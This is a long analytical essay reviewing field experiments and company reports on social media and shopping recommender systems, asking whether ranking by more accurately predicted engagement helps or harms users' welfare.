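In the summer of 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For some of them, the team's browser extension hid any post or comment that a classifier predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, as one of the team explains in ProMarket.

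Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran two parallel experiments on X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. About a tenth of the posts that participants saw at the start were flagged. In one experiment, with 727 people, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for a week. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra flagged posts.

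*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months from September 2024. It compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives. One moved up posts with compassionate or well-reasoned language, and another did the same while moving toxic posts down. Of the other three, one added news from reliable sources, one added posts that defy political stereotypes, and one added political posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

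| | Hiding toxic posts | Moving hostile posts down | Five alternative rankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Facebook, Twitter, YouTube | X | Facebook, Reddit, X |
| Length | Six weeks | One week | Six months |
| Time spent | About 9% less per day on Facebook | Somewhat less | Per day: 0.37 minutes less on Facebook, 0.20 less on Reddit, 0.32 more on X |
| Satisfaction or wellbeing | No field result reported; mixed results in a separate survey | Less anger and sadness while scrolling; no effect afterwards | Slightly worse reported experiences; no effect on wellbeing |

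The entry for time on X in the middle column comes from the revised version of Piccardi and colleagues' paper, which *Science* published in 2025. In the 2024 version, they found no significant change in time, visits, likes or reposts, although the differences leaned towards less use. In the 2025 version, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog reported that they reacted at a slightly higher rate to the posts they did see. Both versions are compatible with a small loss of engagement.

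In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. On those figures, predicting engagement perfectly would lead a ranker to favour political posts, but wouldn't by itself lead it to favour hostile ones over moderate ones.

The increase in time on X in the longest experiment is harder to explain. If X had arranged its feed to keep people there as long as possible, rearranging it should have reduced that time, as happened on Facebook. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's ranking isn't necessarily the best available, even for its business. X's weights could be the reason, since ranking by a score that heavily rewards replies doesn't directly maximize time spent. X's predictions could also have been poor. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations,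 and only poor predictions would bear on the accuracy claim.

Users reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative rankers. Stray and colleagues asked users whether, in the previous two weeks, they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, or come across anything that affected them negatively or seemed bad for the world. A combined score of these answers fell by 0.038 SD. Most of the fall came from the ranker that added news (−0.068) and the one that challenged stereotypes (−0.064). Both replaced political posts that the platform had chosen for users with posts from accounts they didn't follow, and some users may have preferred the original posts.

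The ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones did not detectably worsen this score. It also reduced affective polarization by 0.042 SD, about as much as any of the others. None of the rankers had a detectable effect on wellbeing, which Stray and colleagues measured with five questions about mood, energy and interest in daily life. So the ranking claim depends on what replaces engagement, and two plausible, well-meant alternatives did worse than the platforms' own ranking by users' reports.

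The clearest benefit to users in these experiments was also the shortest-lived. Piccardi and colleagues placed brief surveys in the feed. People shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5 points lower and their sadness nearly 4 points lower on a 100-point scale, and people shown more hostile posts rated both higher by similar amounts. Calm and excitement didn't change. In a survey after the experiment, the groups no longer differed in the emotions they remembered from the week. Stray and colleagues asked a similar question in the feed and found no significant effect, possibly because few people answered it.

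### Why lower use is ambiguous

A fall in use could mean that the new feed is worse or that it is easier to stop using. In the first example from the model of a user with two selves, lowering moreishness from 0.9 to 0.8 shortens sessions by about a quarter and raises utility from 1 to 6. If the user were not hooked at all, and duller content shortened sessions by the same proportion, utility would fall from 10 to 7.4.

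Beknazar-Yuzbashev and his colleagues tried to tell these cases apart with a separate survey experiment of 4,120 people. They varied how toxic the posts were and recorded whether people clicked to see the comments. They then asked how much money each person would want to read similar posts in a future task. Someone who found the posts unpleasant should ask for more. People who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to click. The effect on the amount they asked for was mixed, but some toxic posts raised it.

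This is good evidence for the divergence claim, because the same treatment increased people's engagement and put them off. It is weaker evidence that hiding toxic posts improved anyone's life in the field experiment, because the price a person names for a short reading task reflects a considered judgement about a few posts, not the effect of six weeks without them. The mixed result also means that people objected to only some of what a platform would call toxic. The article in ProMarket concludes only that one should be wary of treating a change in engagement as a change in welfare.

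Users who saw fewer toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube also spent more time on other social media, such as Reddit, so they didn't simply get their time back. They gained if Reddit served them better, but may not have if they went there to find the arguments that had disappeared from Facebook. You can't tell which happened from a fall in one platform's figures either.

The researchers disagree about what the fall in engagement means for companies. The ProMarket article argues that there is a real trade-off between civility and engagement. Brady thinks people have overstated the trade-off, and Stray and colleagues think it is too small to rule out healthier feeds. They could all be right, because their experiments differ. Hiding a post leaves the user with less to read, whereas a ranker that moves it down puts something else in its place. But this dispute is about revenue, and a feed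 that costs a company nothing could still be no better for its users. The rankers that added news and challenged stereotypes appear to have increased time spent on X while making people's reported experiences across the three platforms slightly worse.

Allcott and colleagues studied what happens when people deactivate their accounts. According to Gauthier and colleagues, deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Deactivation during the 2020 election lowered reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that deactivation has political effects, while switching off the algorithm has none, because deactivation also cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

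Deactivation experiments test the effect of using a platform, not the effect of its ranking. A person who deactivates Facebook loses the groups, messages and friends' photographs along with the algorithm. Even a clear gain in wellbeing from quitting wouldn't show that a differently ranked feed would help people, because a chronological feed might have been just as bad for them.

### What changing one person's feed leaves out

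All the feed experiments changed what a few thousand people saw on platforms with millions of users. Authors had no reason to write differently for so few readers, so the stock of posts stayed the same. The experiments therefore miss the main harm in the model of competing authors from *Clickbait vs. Quality*. In the example with two authors, switching everyone from engagement ranking to random choice raised the user's benefit from almost nothing to 0.20. If an experimenter instead gives random choice to one user and leaves everyone else's feed alone, the authors carry on as before, and that user gets a benefit of only about 0.01. The experimenter would conclude that engagement ranking does almost no harm, although the harm is about twenty times what the experiment measured.

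Stray and colleagues expect a similar underestimate in their own results, because politicians, journalists and other prominent authors might write more constructive posts if a whole platform rewarded them. But authors can also learn to game a new ranker, for example by faking compassion if it rewards compassionate language. An experiment on a small share of users would not show how well that works.

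Users also write posts, and in the toxicity experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts went on to write less toxic ones themselves. If everyone's feed had changed, each person would have benefited both from the hidden posts and from other people writing less toxic ones. The platforms' own models also stayed the same. Facebook and the others kept sending the treated users as many toxic posts as before, before any were hidden, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would recommend after retraining on the reactions of a whole population with less toxic feeds.

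Finally, individual assignment mixes up the value of a feed with the harm of being the only person without it. Suppose a platform harms each user by 2 units, through wasted evenings and bad temper, but a group of friends makes all its plans there, which is worth 3 to each of them. Anyone who leaves alone loses 1. If the friends all left and made their plans elsewhere, each would gain 2. An experiment that pays one person to leave would find a loss, even though the whole group would be better off leaving together.

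None of the feed experiments measures this disadvantage. It is probably smaller when people get a differently ranked feed than when they deactivate their accounts, because they can still read friends' messages and join their groups. But someone who is the only one not seeing an argument in their feed may feel left out, and may rate the calmer feed lower than they would if their friends had it too.

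## Evidence from changing how well the system predicts

Most of the feed experiments replaced one ranking rule with another. A direct test of the accuracy claim would keep the posts and the rule the same and change only the prediction model that the rule uses. Researchers would then measure welfare separately from engagement, for instance by asking users about a random sample of the posts they saw, or by asking after a month whether they would keep that feed.

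Such a test needs several levels of accuracy because the effect can change direction as accuracy increases, which happened with the model that learned first about value and then about pull. Comparing only the perfect version of that model with a random feed would suggest that prediction is good for users, but would not show that the last round of improvement removed more than half of the benefit.

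How researchers make a model worse also matters, as the two equally accurate predictors in the selection example showed. Adding random noise to a good model is easy, but a platform's older models probably also lacked whole kinds of information. The most informative test would compare a platform's current model with the ones it used one, two and three years ago.

No study published by late 2026 seems to meet all these conditions. Northwestern University described a Bluesky experiment that measured people's enjoyment, but it varied the ranking rule, not the accuracy of the predictions. The closest tests either remove personalized predictions or retrain a shop's model on poorer data.

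### Taking personal predictions away

The largest test, reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025), took place on a TikTok-like app in India with about 200 million users. In February 2023 the app, which Kalra gives the pseudonym TipTop, stopped personalizing the feeds of about 2 million randomly chosen users. Another 6 million kept the usual feed, which ranks posts to keep people on the app for as long as possible. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but didn't know they were in one, so they had no reason to change their behavior for the researcher. The main results cover the first month and are limited to the 231,814 people who used the app in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022.

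The app stores each user's tastes as a list of numbers and scores posts against it. Its engineers replaced the treated users' lists with random numbers close to the average user's. The pool of posts and the scoring procedure stayed the same, but the model worked from the wrong tastes. Kalra calls this random content delivery, but it is closer to the ideal test than that name suggests.

Without personal predictions, the average user spent 35 per cent less time on the app, or about five minutes less a day. Users viewed only 14 per cent fewer posts, so they also spent about a quarter less time on each one. They saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts, meaning those whose text Google's Perspective software scored above a threshold for rudeness and abuse. By these averages, about half of that drop came from users viewing fewer posts and half from a smaller share of them being toxic.

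The averages conceal opposite effects on different users. Kalra sorted people into fifths by how toxic their feeds had been before the experiment.

| | Least toxic fifth | All users | Most toxic fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed in a month, personalized feed | 10 | 19 | 38 |
| Toxic posts viewed in a month, personalization off | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Change in all posts viewed | no fall | −14% | −23% |
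| Change in toxic posts shared | no rise | −20% | −34% |

The accurate model had been showing more toxic posts to people who engaged with them and fewer to people who didn't. When it stopped doing this, the share of toxic posts rose for the two-fifths of users who had seen the least of them and fell for the rest. This partly supports the conjecture that a more personalized ranker on Bluesky would show most people less outrage, though on TipTop the accurate model reduced toxic posts for only two-fifths of users.

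It is less clear whether the model harmed the users to whom it showed the most toxic posts, because they seem to have wanted those posts. With personalization off, users became 18 per cent more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. They also searched more, although searching accounted for only about one in ten thousand posts viewed, and the most affected users told surveyors that they were spending more time on other platforms. Treated users' political attitudes stayed the same as everyone else's, and the survey was large enough to rule out a shift of 5 percentage points. Kalra concludes that people's tastes for such content are mostly fixed, and estimates that a 1 per cent cut in exposure lowers sharing by only 0.16 per cent. But most of the toxic political posts attack India's Muslim minority, so much of the harm may fall on people other than the viewer, which a standard that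 counts only the user's own welfare would miss.

Kalra takes the fall in use as a sign that people value personalization, though some may have found the new feed easier to stop using. Kalra originally planned to measure welfare directly. *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media* (Kalra, 2023), a registration of the experiment, listed users' wellbeing and their willingness to pay for personalization among the outcomes. The 2025 paper mentions a survey on mental health at the end of the eleven months but leaves the results to future work. Those results could be the best evidence anyone has collected on the accuracy claim.

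Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, ran a cleaner comparison at Spotify in the spring of 2019. Their 852,937 participants were paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast there. All of them saw a shelf of ten shows called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. For about half, the shelf held the ten shows a neural network predicted they would follow, based mainly on the music they listened to. The others saw the ten most popular shows among people of their own gender, age group and country. Both lists were meant to get people to listen to podcasts, and the popular list can be thought of as a cruder prediction that uses less information about the person.

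Over two weeks, the personal list raised podcast streams per user by 29 per cent and the number of people who tried a podcast by 36 per cent. The whole increase in streams came from people who would otherwise not have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly less with the personal list than with the popular one.

Among people who listened, the personal list also reduced the variety of each person's listening by about 11.5 per cent. Holtz and colleagues measured variety with an index that is zero when all of a person's listening falls in one category, such as comedy or true crime, and highest when it is spread evenly over all categories. The list also made listeners about 6 per cent less like one another. Both effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended.

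Spotify's users lost some content diversity as predictions improved, and content diversity is one of the features that the designers leave out of the proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example. Losing it lowers welfare by definition in that example, but a real person who tries one history podcast, loves it and listens to nothing else has no variety and can be happy with that. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier research in which Spotify users with more varied habits were less likely to leave and more likely to start paying, but this may be because keen listeners explore more. The researchers say they did not consider whether the recommendations made users better or worse off. Two weeks is also too short to look for the long-run benefit of errors in Knight's simulation, which depends on people getting tired of their favourites.

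### Why removing personalization changes more than accuracy

Unlike a personal list, a list of popular podcasts gives people shows they can talk about with friends and a rough sign of quality. If people had liked the popular list better for either reason, that wouldn't have been evidence about whether accurate prediction is harmful. A feed built for the average user, like TipTop's, contains more variety than most people are used to, and they have to work harder to find what they like. TipTop's users had also spent months training the app on their tastes and then lost the benefit overnight, so some of the fall in use could be due to annoyance at the change.

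Switching personalization off also tests a much larger change than the one a company with a personalized feed considers each month, which is whether to replace a good model with a slightly better one. It compares the current model with a feed based on almost no information about the user. Even if users clearly gained from personalization overall, the latest improvement could have hurt them, as in the example where value peaked halfway.

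### Shops, where better prediction seems to help

Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, came closest to varying accuracy alone. They worked with Wayfair, an American online retailer of furniture and home goods. Apple's Safari browser may delete a shopper's browsing history after seven days of inactivity, and a shop then no longer recognises a customer who comes back. To estimate the effect of this, Korganbekova and Zuber retrained Wayfair's own ranking model on only the latest seven days of each customer's browsing. The model's prediction accuracy fell by nearly half.

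The researchers simulated how shoppers would respond to the poorer rankings instead of showing them to real customers. They used a model of how people view, click on and buy products, fitted to experimental data. Simulated consumer welfare was about 30 per cent lower with the poorest data than with the full data, falling from $25 to $18, and shoppers who cared most about price lost the most. A method that guesses which visits belong to the same person recovered up to 56 per cent of the lost welfare. Simulated welfare therefore rose with each improvement in the data.

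This is weaker evidence against the accuracy claim than it looks, because the welfare measure depends on behaviour. The simulation estimates what products are worth to people from their clicks and purchases, and it assumes that a shopper who clicks on a product learns its true value. No simulated shopper buys a sofa because of a flattering photograph and then regrets it, so the simulation can hardly detect the kind of harm that the accuracy claim is about.

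Real customers do regret purchases, and the shop records their returns. Before running the simulation, Korganbekova and Zuber compared personalized rankings with a plain list of bestsellers in an experiment with 9 million customers over two years. Customers with personalized rankings were 10 per cent less likely to return what they bought, and 2.3 per cent more likely to buy again in the same category. Returning furniture takes effort, and people do it after living with the item for a while, so a fall in returns is better evidence of welfare than a rise in clicks. However, the two groups bought different products, and some products are easier to send back. The result also comes from switching personalization on and off, so it has the same limits as the TipTop and Spotify results.

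Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a similar experiment at a large online retailer. Personalized rankings led shoppers to look at more products and buy more than a bestseller list did. They then used a model of search to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what the buyer pays. They also inferred from the rankings that the retailer gave some weight to its own profit, which doesn't benefit shoppers. Personalization still raised consumer surplus substantially, so better prediction evidently doesn't always harm users when the target is somewhat wrong.

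Purchases probably track welfare better than scrolling does. A shopper sees the price and has to give up something else to pay it. Choosing a dining table takes days, and the shopper can reconsider in each session, whereas a user decides whether to watch the next video in about a second. Mistaken purchases are also easier to undo. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, point out that shoppers can often get their money back, while someone who drives across town to a disappointing restaurant can't recover the time. An evening spent on a feed can't be recovered either. In the selection formula, a purchase probably contains more value and less pull than a minute of watching does, and better prediction is more likely to help when the proxy contains more value.

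The results from shops show that the accuracy claim is not true of recommender systems in general, at least if returns and purchases are a fair guide to welfare. They don't show that it is false for social media. Some purchases are also unlike buying a table, so a shop that sells lottery tickets or late-night snacks might have the same problem as a feed.

Better matching can also hurt shoppers through prices. *The Personalization Paradox* (Kaye, 2025) uses Expedia data to study hotel rankings, and is one of the few studies with more than two levels of personalization. The simplest of its four recommenders uses only the hotels' features, and the others add, in turn, the search, the traveller's characteristics and the traveller's past purchases. If hotel prices stay fixed, personalization raises consumer surplus. But a hotel that appears mainly to people who already prefer it has less reason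 to keep its price low, so personalization improves matches while weakening price competition. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2017) studies a firm that uses its predictions to set a different price for each customer. As the firm's data become finer, consumer surplus neither rises nor falls steadily. Losses of this kind could occur even if the recommender optimized for exactly what customers want, so they aren't proxy damage. Like the harm from authors who write for the ranking, they arise because better prediction changes how other people behave.

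### Whether models learn snap reactions first

Under the selection formula, whether the accuracy claim holds depends on what a model learns as it improves. Agan and colleagues studied the related question of whether algorithms pick up biases from what people do without thinking. They started from psychological research showing that people are more prejudiced in snap decisions than in slow ones. In a laboratory experiment, algorithms trained on more automatic choices were more biased.

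They then audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. One ranked friends' posts in the News Feed, where people react quickly and without much thought. The other suggested new friends, whom people choose more carefully. The News Feed was less likely to show white Americans posts by their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslims in India posts by their Hindu friends. Agan and colleagues detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

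These findings fit Lerman's argument that systems trained on fast reactions will favour whatever triggers them. A model that predicted those reactions perfectly would fully reproduce the bias. But Agan and colleagues varied how automatic the behaviour was, both in the laboratory and by comparing the two algorithms, and not how accurately the algorithms predicted it, so their results don't show which kind of behaviour a model learns first. The two Facebook algorithms also differ in many ways besides the care people take. One ranks posts from existing friends and the other ranks people the user hasn't yet befriended, so the bias could be affected by what is ranked or by whether the people are already friends.

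### What companies report about stronger models

Companies routinely test new ranking models on random groups of users, so they have most of what the ideal experiment requires, but they mainly publish results about engagement. For example, four of the Spotify experiment's six authors worked for the company, and their paper reports streams and variety but not whether users said they liked the podcasts.

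*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to rank recommendations on Pinterest, where people collect images called pins. The team wanted the ranking to serve people's long-term use of the site as well as their next click. Retention, meaning whether people come back and stay active, is hard to predict directly because the evidence arrives late and any one recommendation has little effect on it. The team therefore looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts a later return. They report consistent gains in engagement and retention from online tests, and Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, related pins, search and notifications.

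The team chose signals that predicted retention, could be observed during the visit, and added information that other signals didn't supply. None of these criteria concerns whether users are satisfied. The new signals also change what the system predicts, so the gains can't be attributed to better prediction of the old target.

The team also found that people who clicked on many pins were more likely to become regular users, largely because they saw more pins. When people clicked on more of the pins they saw than they usually did, this was associated with less regular use later, while saving pins was still associated with more. A model that got better only at predicting clicks might therefore not even increase retention.

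Retention is a stricter test than clicks, since people who get nothing from an app will eventually leave. But it can't show how much the people who stay are getting. The user with two selves, for example, keeps opening the app until a visit is worth nothing.

### The sleep campaign that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. For about a week, it added a small bonus to the scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The bonus ended for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed, and it did not change the scores of other videos. About 18 per cent of the treated users received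 a clip, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Luo and colleagues followed 200,000 users. During the campaign, the treated group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app in the small hours than the control group, and 2.18 per cent more time overall, which would be a little over two minutes a day for a typical user. After the clips stopped, overall use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks, and night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher after eight.

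Their explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn whether they liked them. The campaign forced it to show those users more, and it used their reactions to update its estimates of their tastes. Knight's straddling curator and the platform in Besbes and colleagues' model have much the same problem, because neither learns about things it doesn't show.

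Several findings support this. For eight weeks after the campaign, treated users' feeds contained more videos about games, anime and sport, and fewer about cars, farming and books. Categories that had appeared more often alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the campaign generally gained more. In almost every category, users also played a larger share of the videos they were shown, as one would expect if the system had become better at choosing for them. Viewing of live broadcasts, which this recommender did not handle, did not increase.

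However, nobody measured the recommender's accuracy directly. Games also gained much more than celebrity videos, which is a little odd if the system had mainly learned which users liked celebrities. Luo and colleagues expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates are consistent with this, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that the clips may have made people like the app more in general, though they think this is unlikely to be the main cause. It is also surprising that one clip could have such lasting effects when a typical user is shown about 400 videos a day.

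If their explanation is right, this is the clearest case in the field of better prediction working against a goal someone had stated in advance. The platform's targets stayed the same, its knowledge of users improved, and people stayed up later. Proxy damage went up if judged by sleep, but may have gone down if judged by enjoyment, since users found more videos they wanted to watch. Knight also recommends this kind of exploration, and it helps users in Besbes and colleagues' model. Luo and colleagues measured neither sleep nor satisfaction, and they leave open how users' welfare was affected.

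## Evidence from changing what is predicted

The video platform that urged its viewers to go to bed could have made its predictions less accurate, or kept them accurate but predicted something else. YouTube and Facebook have both tried changing what they predict.

### YouTube's three targets

Until 2012, YouTube designed its recommendations to produce views. In a post that year, it said this had rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks, whether or not people went on to watch them. In a 2021 YouTube post, Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at the company, gave the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The person clicks on one video after another but finds only fans talking about the match in their bedrooms. A system that rewards clicks counts each of those clicks as a success.

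The switch to watch time began with suggested videos in March 2012, and YouTube then extended it to search. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, while watch time rose. This doesn't show which measure was closer to users' welfare. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, which is the same assumption the platform makes in the model of a user with two selves.

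By 2016 the prediction tool had matured, according to Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer whom Arab News quoted in November 2017. Recommendations produced 70 per cent of watch time by then, up from 40 per cent in early 2014. But McFadden had watched a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and noticed that the company's data didn't record how much he liked it. He also worried that too many people thought the hours they spent each night on sports highlights and make-up tutorials were wasted. So from January 2017, YouTube surveyed nearly a tenth of its users about videos they had watched, and used the answers to predict which videos people would rank among their best.

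This order of events fits the accuracy claim, since the complaint about wasted hours came after the predictions had improved. It would also fit if the amount of waste had stayed constant and engineers had only just turned their attention to it. McFadden's worry is not a measurement, and in these posts YouTube gives figures for views and watch time but not for satisfaction before and after each switch.

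By 2021 YouTube was counting "valued watchtime", meaning time spent on videos that viewers gave four or five stars out of five in a survey. Few viewers answer the survey, so a model predicts how the others would have rated the videos. YouTube checks the model against survey ratings kept out of its training data. This catches errors in predicting the ratings but can't show whether the ratings are a good guide to welfare.

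YouTube does not always defer to users' reported satisfaction. Goodrow admitted in 2017 that people report satisfaction with videos claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. In 2021 he wrote that the company overrules satisfaction in such cases, using classifiers trained on human evaluators' judgements. The new target therefore reflects a different standard of welfare, which includes the accuracy of people's beliefs and the interests of people other than the user.

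Goodrow also reports that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. If demoting videos raises watch time, the ranker wasn't maximizing it. At least some of these videos therefore seem to have ranked highly because the system predicted watch time badly, although YouTube has an interest in saying that demoting them didn't reduce watch time.

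Watch time can still be high for videos that disappoint their viewers. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, YouTube's Beaupré points out that someone may stay to the end of a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. Beaupré thinks no single metric is a good indicator of value.

### Facebook's meaningful interactions

Facebook's best-known change of target made some things worse. In January 2018, Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would prioritize posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but get more from it.

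Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe internal documents that give a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new measure, meaningful social interactions (MSI), gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points based on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

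Later that year the head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook about the success of one of the company's own posts, a list of things that white people supposedly say. It had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all of these counted as significant, they were worth as much as 870,000 likes before multipliers. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had its own reasons to complain, but Facebook's researchers also found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had increased the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. Experiments that change a few people's feeds can't detect this kind of response from authors.

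In Facebook's tests in August 2018, time on the site had fallen, as Zuckerberg predicted, and the decline in comments had slowed. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. The number of people using the site each day had mostly improved, so a platform that judged the new target by whether people kept coming back would have considered it a success. Yet in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

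The fixes that seem to have worked changed the ranking target. One part of Facebook's ranking formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if the model predicted that people would share or comment on it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but didn't want to launch it if it reduced MSI much. Facebook also cut the weight of the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and then, in September 2020, to zero, according to CBS News. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that the company's data scientists found that people then got less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content.

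Another fix kept the same prediction target but halved the score of posts that a classifier flagged as bad. This often failed because a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. Scores that large also suggest that the results about heavy-tailed measures are relevant to at least one real feed.

Facebook replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company has a team to limit the damage. Both points are reasonable, but neither contradicts the surveys in which users said their feeds had got worse.

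Some of the harm from ranking may remain whatever target and weights a company chooses. In a May 2018 internal presentation, "Is Ranking Good?", a Facebook employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", because use drops wherever the company turns ranking off. But according to Gizmodo, the employee also argued that ranking makes the overall experience worse and changes how people add friends in a way that discourages personal sharing.

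### How good the target needs to be

The selection formula can compare a better target with a better predictor. If the predictor's only error is noise, then

mean value of the chosen posts = i × r × ρ × SD(V)

Here i is the selection intensity, r is the correlation between the predictions and the target, and ρ is the correlation between the target and value. In the feed example, the correlation between engagement and value is 0.45, so a perfect predictor of engagement gives a mean value of 0.78, as before.

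Suppose that people's survey answers have a correlation of 0.8 with value, but the platform can predict those answers only with a correlation of 0.6. Ranking by predicted answers gives 0.84, slightly more than ranking by perfectly predicted engagement. The two methods are equal when the platform predicts the answers with a correlation of 0.56. A platform can therefore predict a good target quite badly and still do as well as it would by predicting engagement perfectly.

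Because r and ρ multiply, accuracy helps users more when the target is better. A target with a positive ρ beats a random feed at any positive accuracy. When ρ is negative, adding noise to the predictions can't make the feed better than random. The formula leaves out cases in which some error is useful, such as when users tire of their favourites.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

The most direct comparison of two prediction targets is an experiment by Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones, both from a person's reactions to other articles.

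New participants then rated 42 articles and received a recommendation from the remaining ten. The researchers randomly assigned each person to get the article with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or a random one. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. The table compares the 2,504 participants, out of 6,488, who were in one of the two personalized groups and would have received a different article in the other. Apart from the first and last rows, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale.

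| | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Found it enjoyable | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the other model was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. People who read the ideal recommendations had less fun but felt better off, so which target served them better depends on how welfare is defined. People said they would pay more for the ideal recommendations, though they never actually had to pay.

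The difference in clicks matters because, on a real platform, people mostly benefit only from articles they open. If the bottom of the scale means no benefit, people who decline an article get nothing, and those who accept benefit as much as the average reader, then the expected benefit of a recommendation is about 1.14 points with the actual target and 1.16 with the ideal one, so almost all of the ideal target's advantage disappears. Khambatta and colleagues tested whether the target affected people who had chosen to read their article differently from those who hadn't, and found no such difference in feeling better off. This supports the result for people who read the article, but those who scroll past it still don't benefit.

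The ten articles also exaggerate how often the two targets conflict in ordinary reading, because the researchers picked them partly for large gaps between what people actually wanted and what they ideally wanted. The study measured "actual" preferences by asking people, so a platform that learned only from clicks might do worse than this version did.

Both personalized groups did better than the random group on every measure, including feeling better off. Predicting what people actually wanted therefore helped them compared with random choice, though predicting what they ideally wanted helped more. The models' predictions were off by an average of about 25 points on a 100-point scale, and their top pick was among a person's real top three of ten a little over half the time, compared with 30 per cent by chance. Khambatta and colleagues expect a company with more data to find larger differences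 between the two targets. That is plausible, since each model would then more reliably recommend what scores highest on its target.

### Meta's survey model for Reels

Meta has tried something similar on a much larger scale with Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company now asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers weight the answers to correct for who gets asked and who replies, then train a small additional model to predict whether a viewer would give a favourable answer.

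| | Old rule of thumb | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos classified correctly (accuracy) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Chosen videos that did match (precision) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Matching videos that it found (recall) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39 per cent of the videos in the test matched the viewer's interests. Always predicting "no match" would have been right for 61 per cent of them, slightly more often than the old rule. The figures also imply that the correlation between prediction and answer rose from about 0.14 with the old rule to 0.41 with the new model. That is a large improvement, but the new model still misses a third of the videos that people say interest them.

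The survey model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of engagement, so better predictions of likes and watch time can also improve the survey predictions. An engagement score counts a video's pull on users as well as its value to them, but a survey model can use the same information to discount the pull. If people often watch a certain kind of video to the end and then say that it didn't interest them, the model can learn to rank such videos lower.

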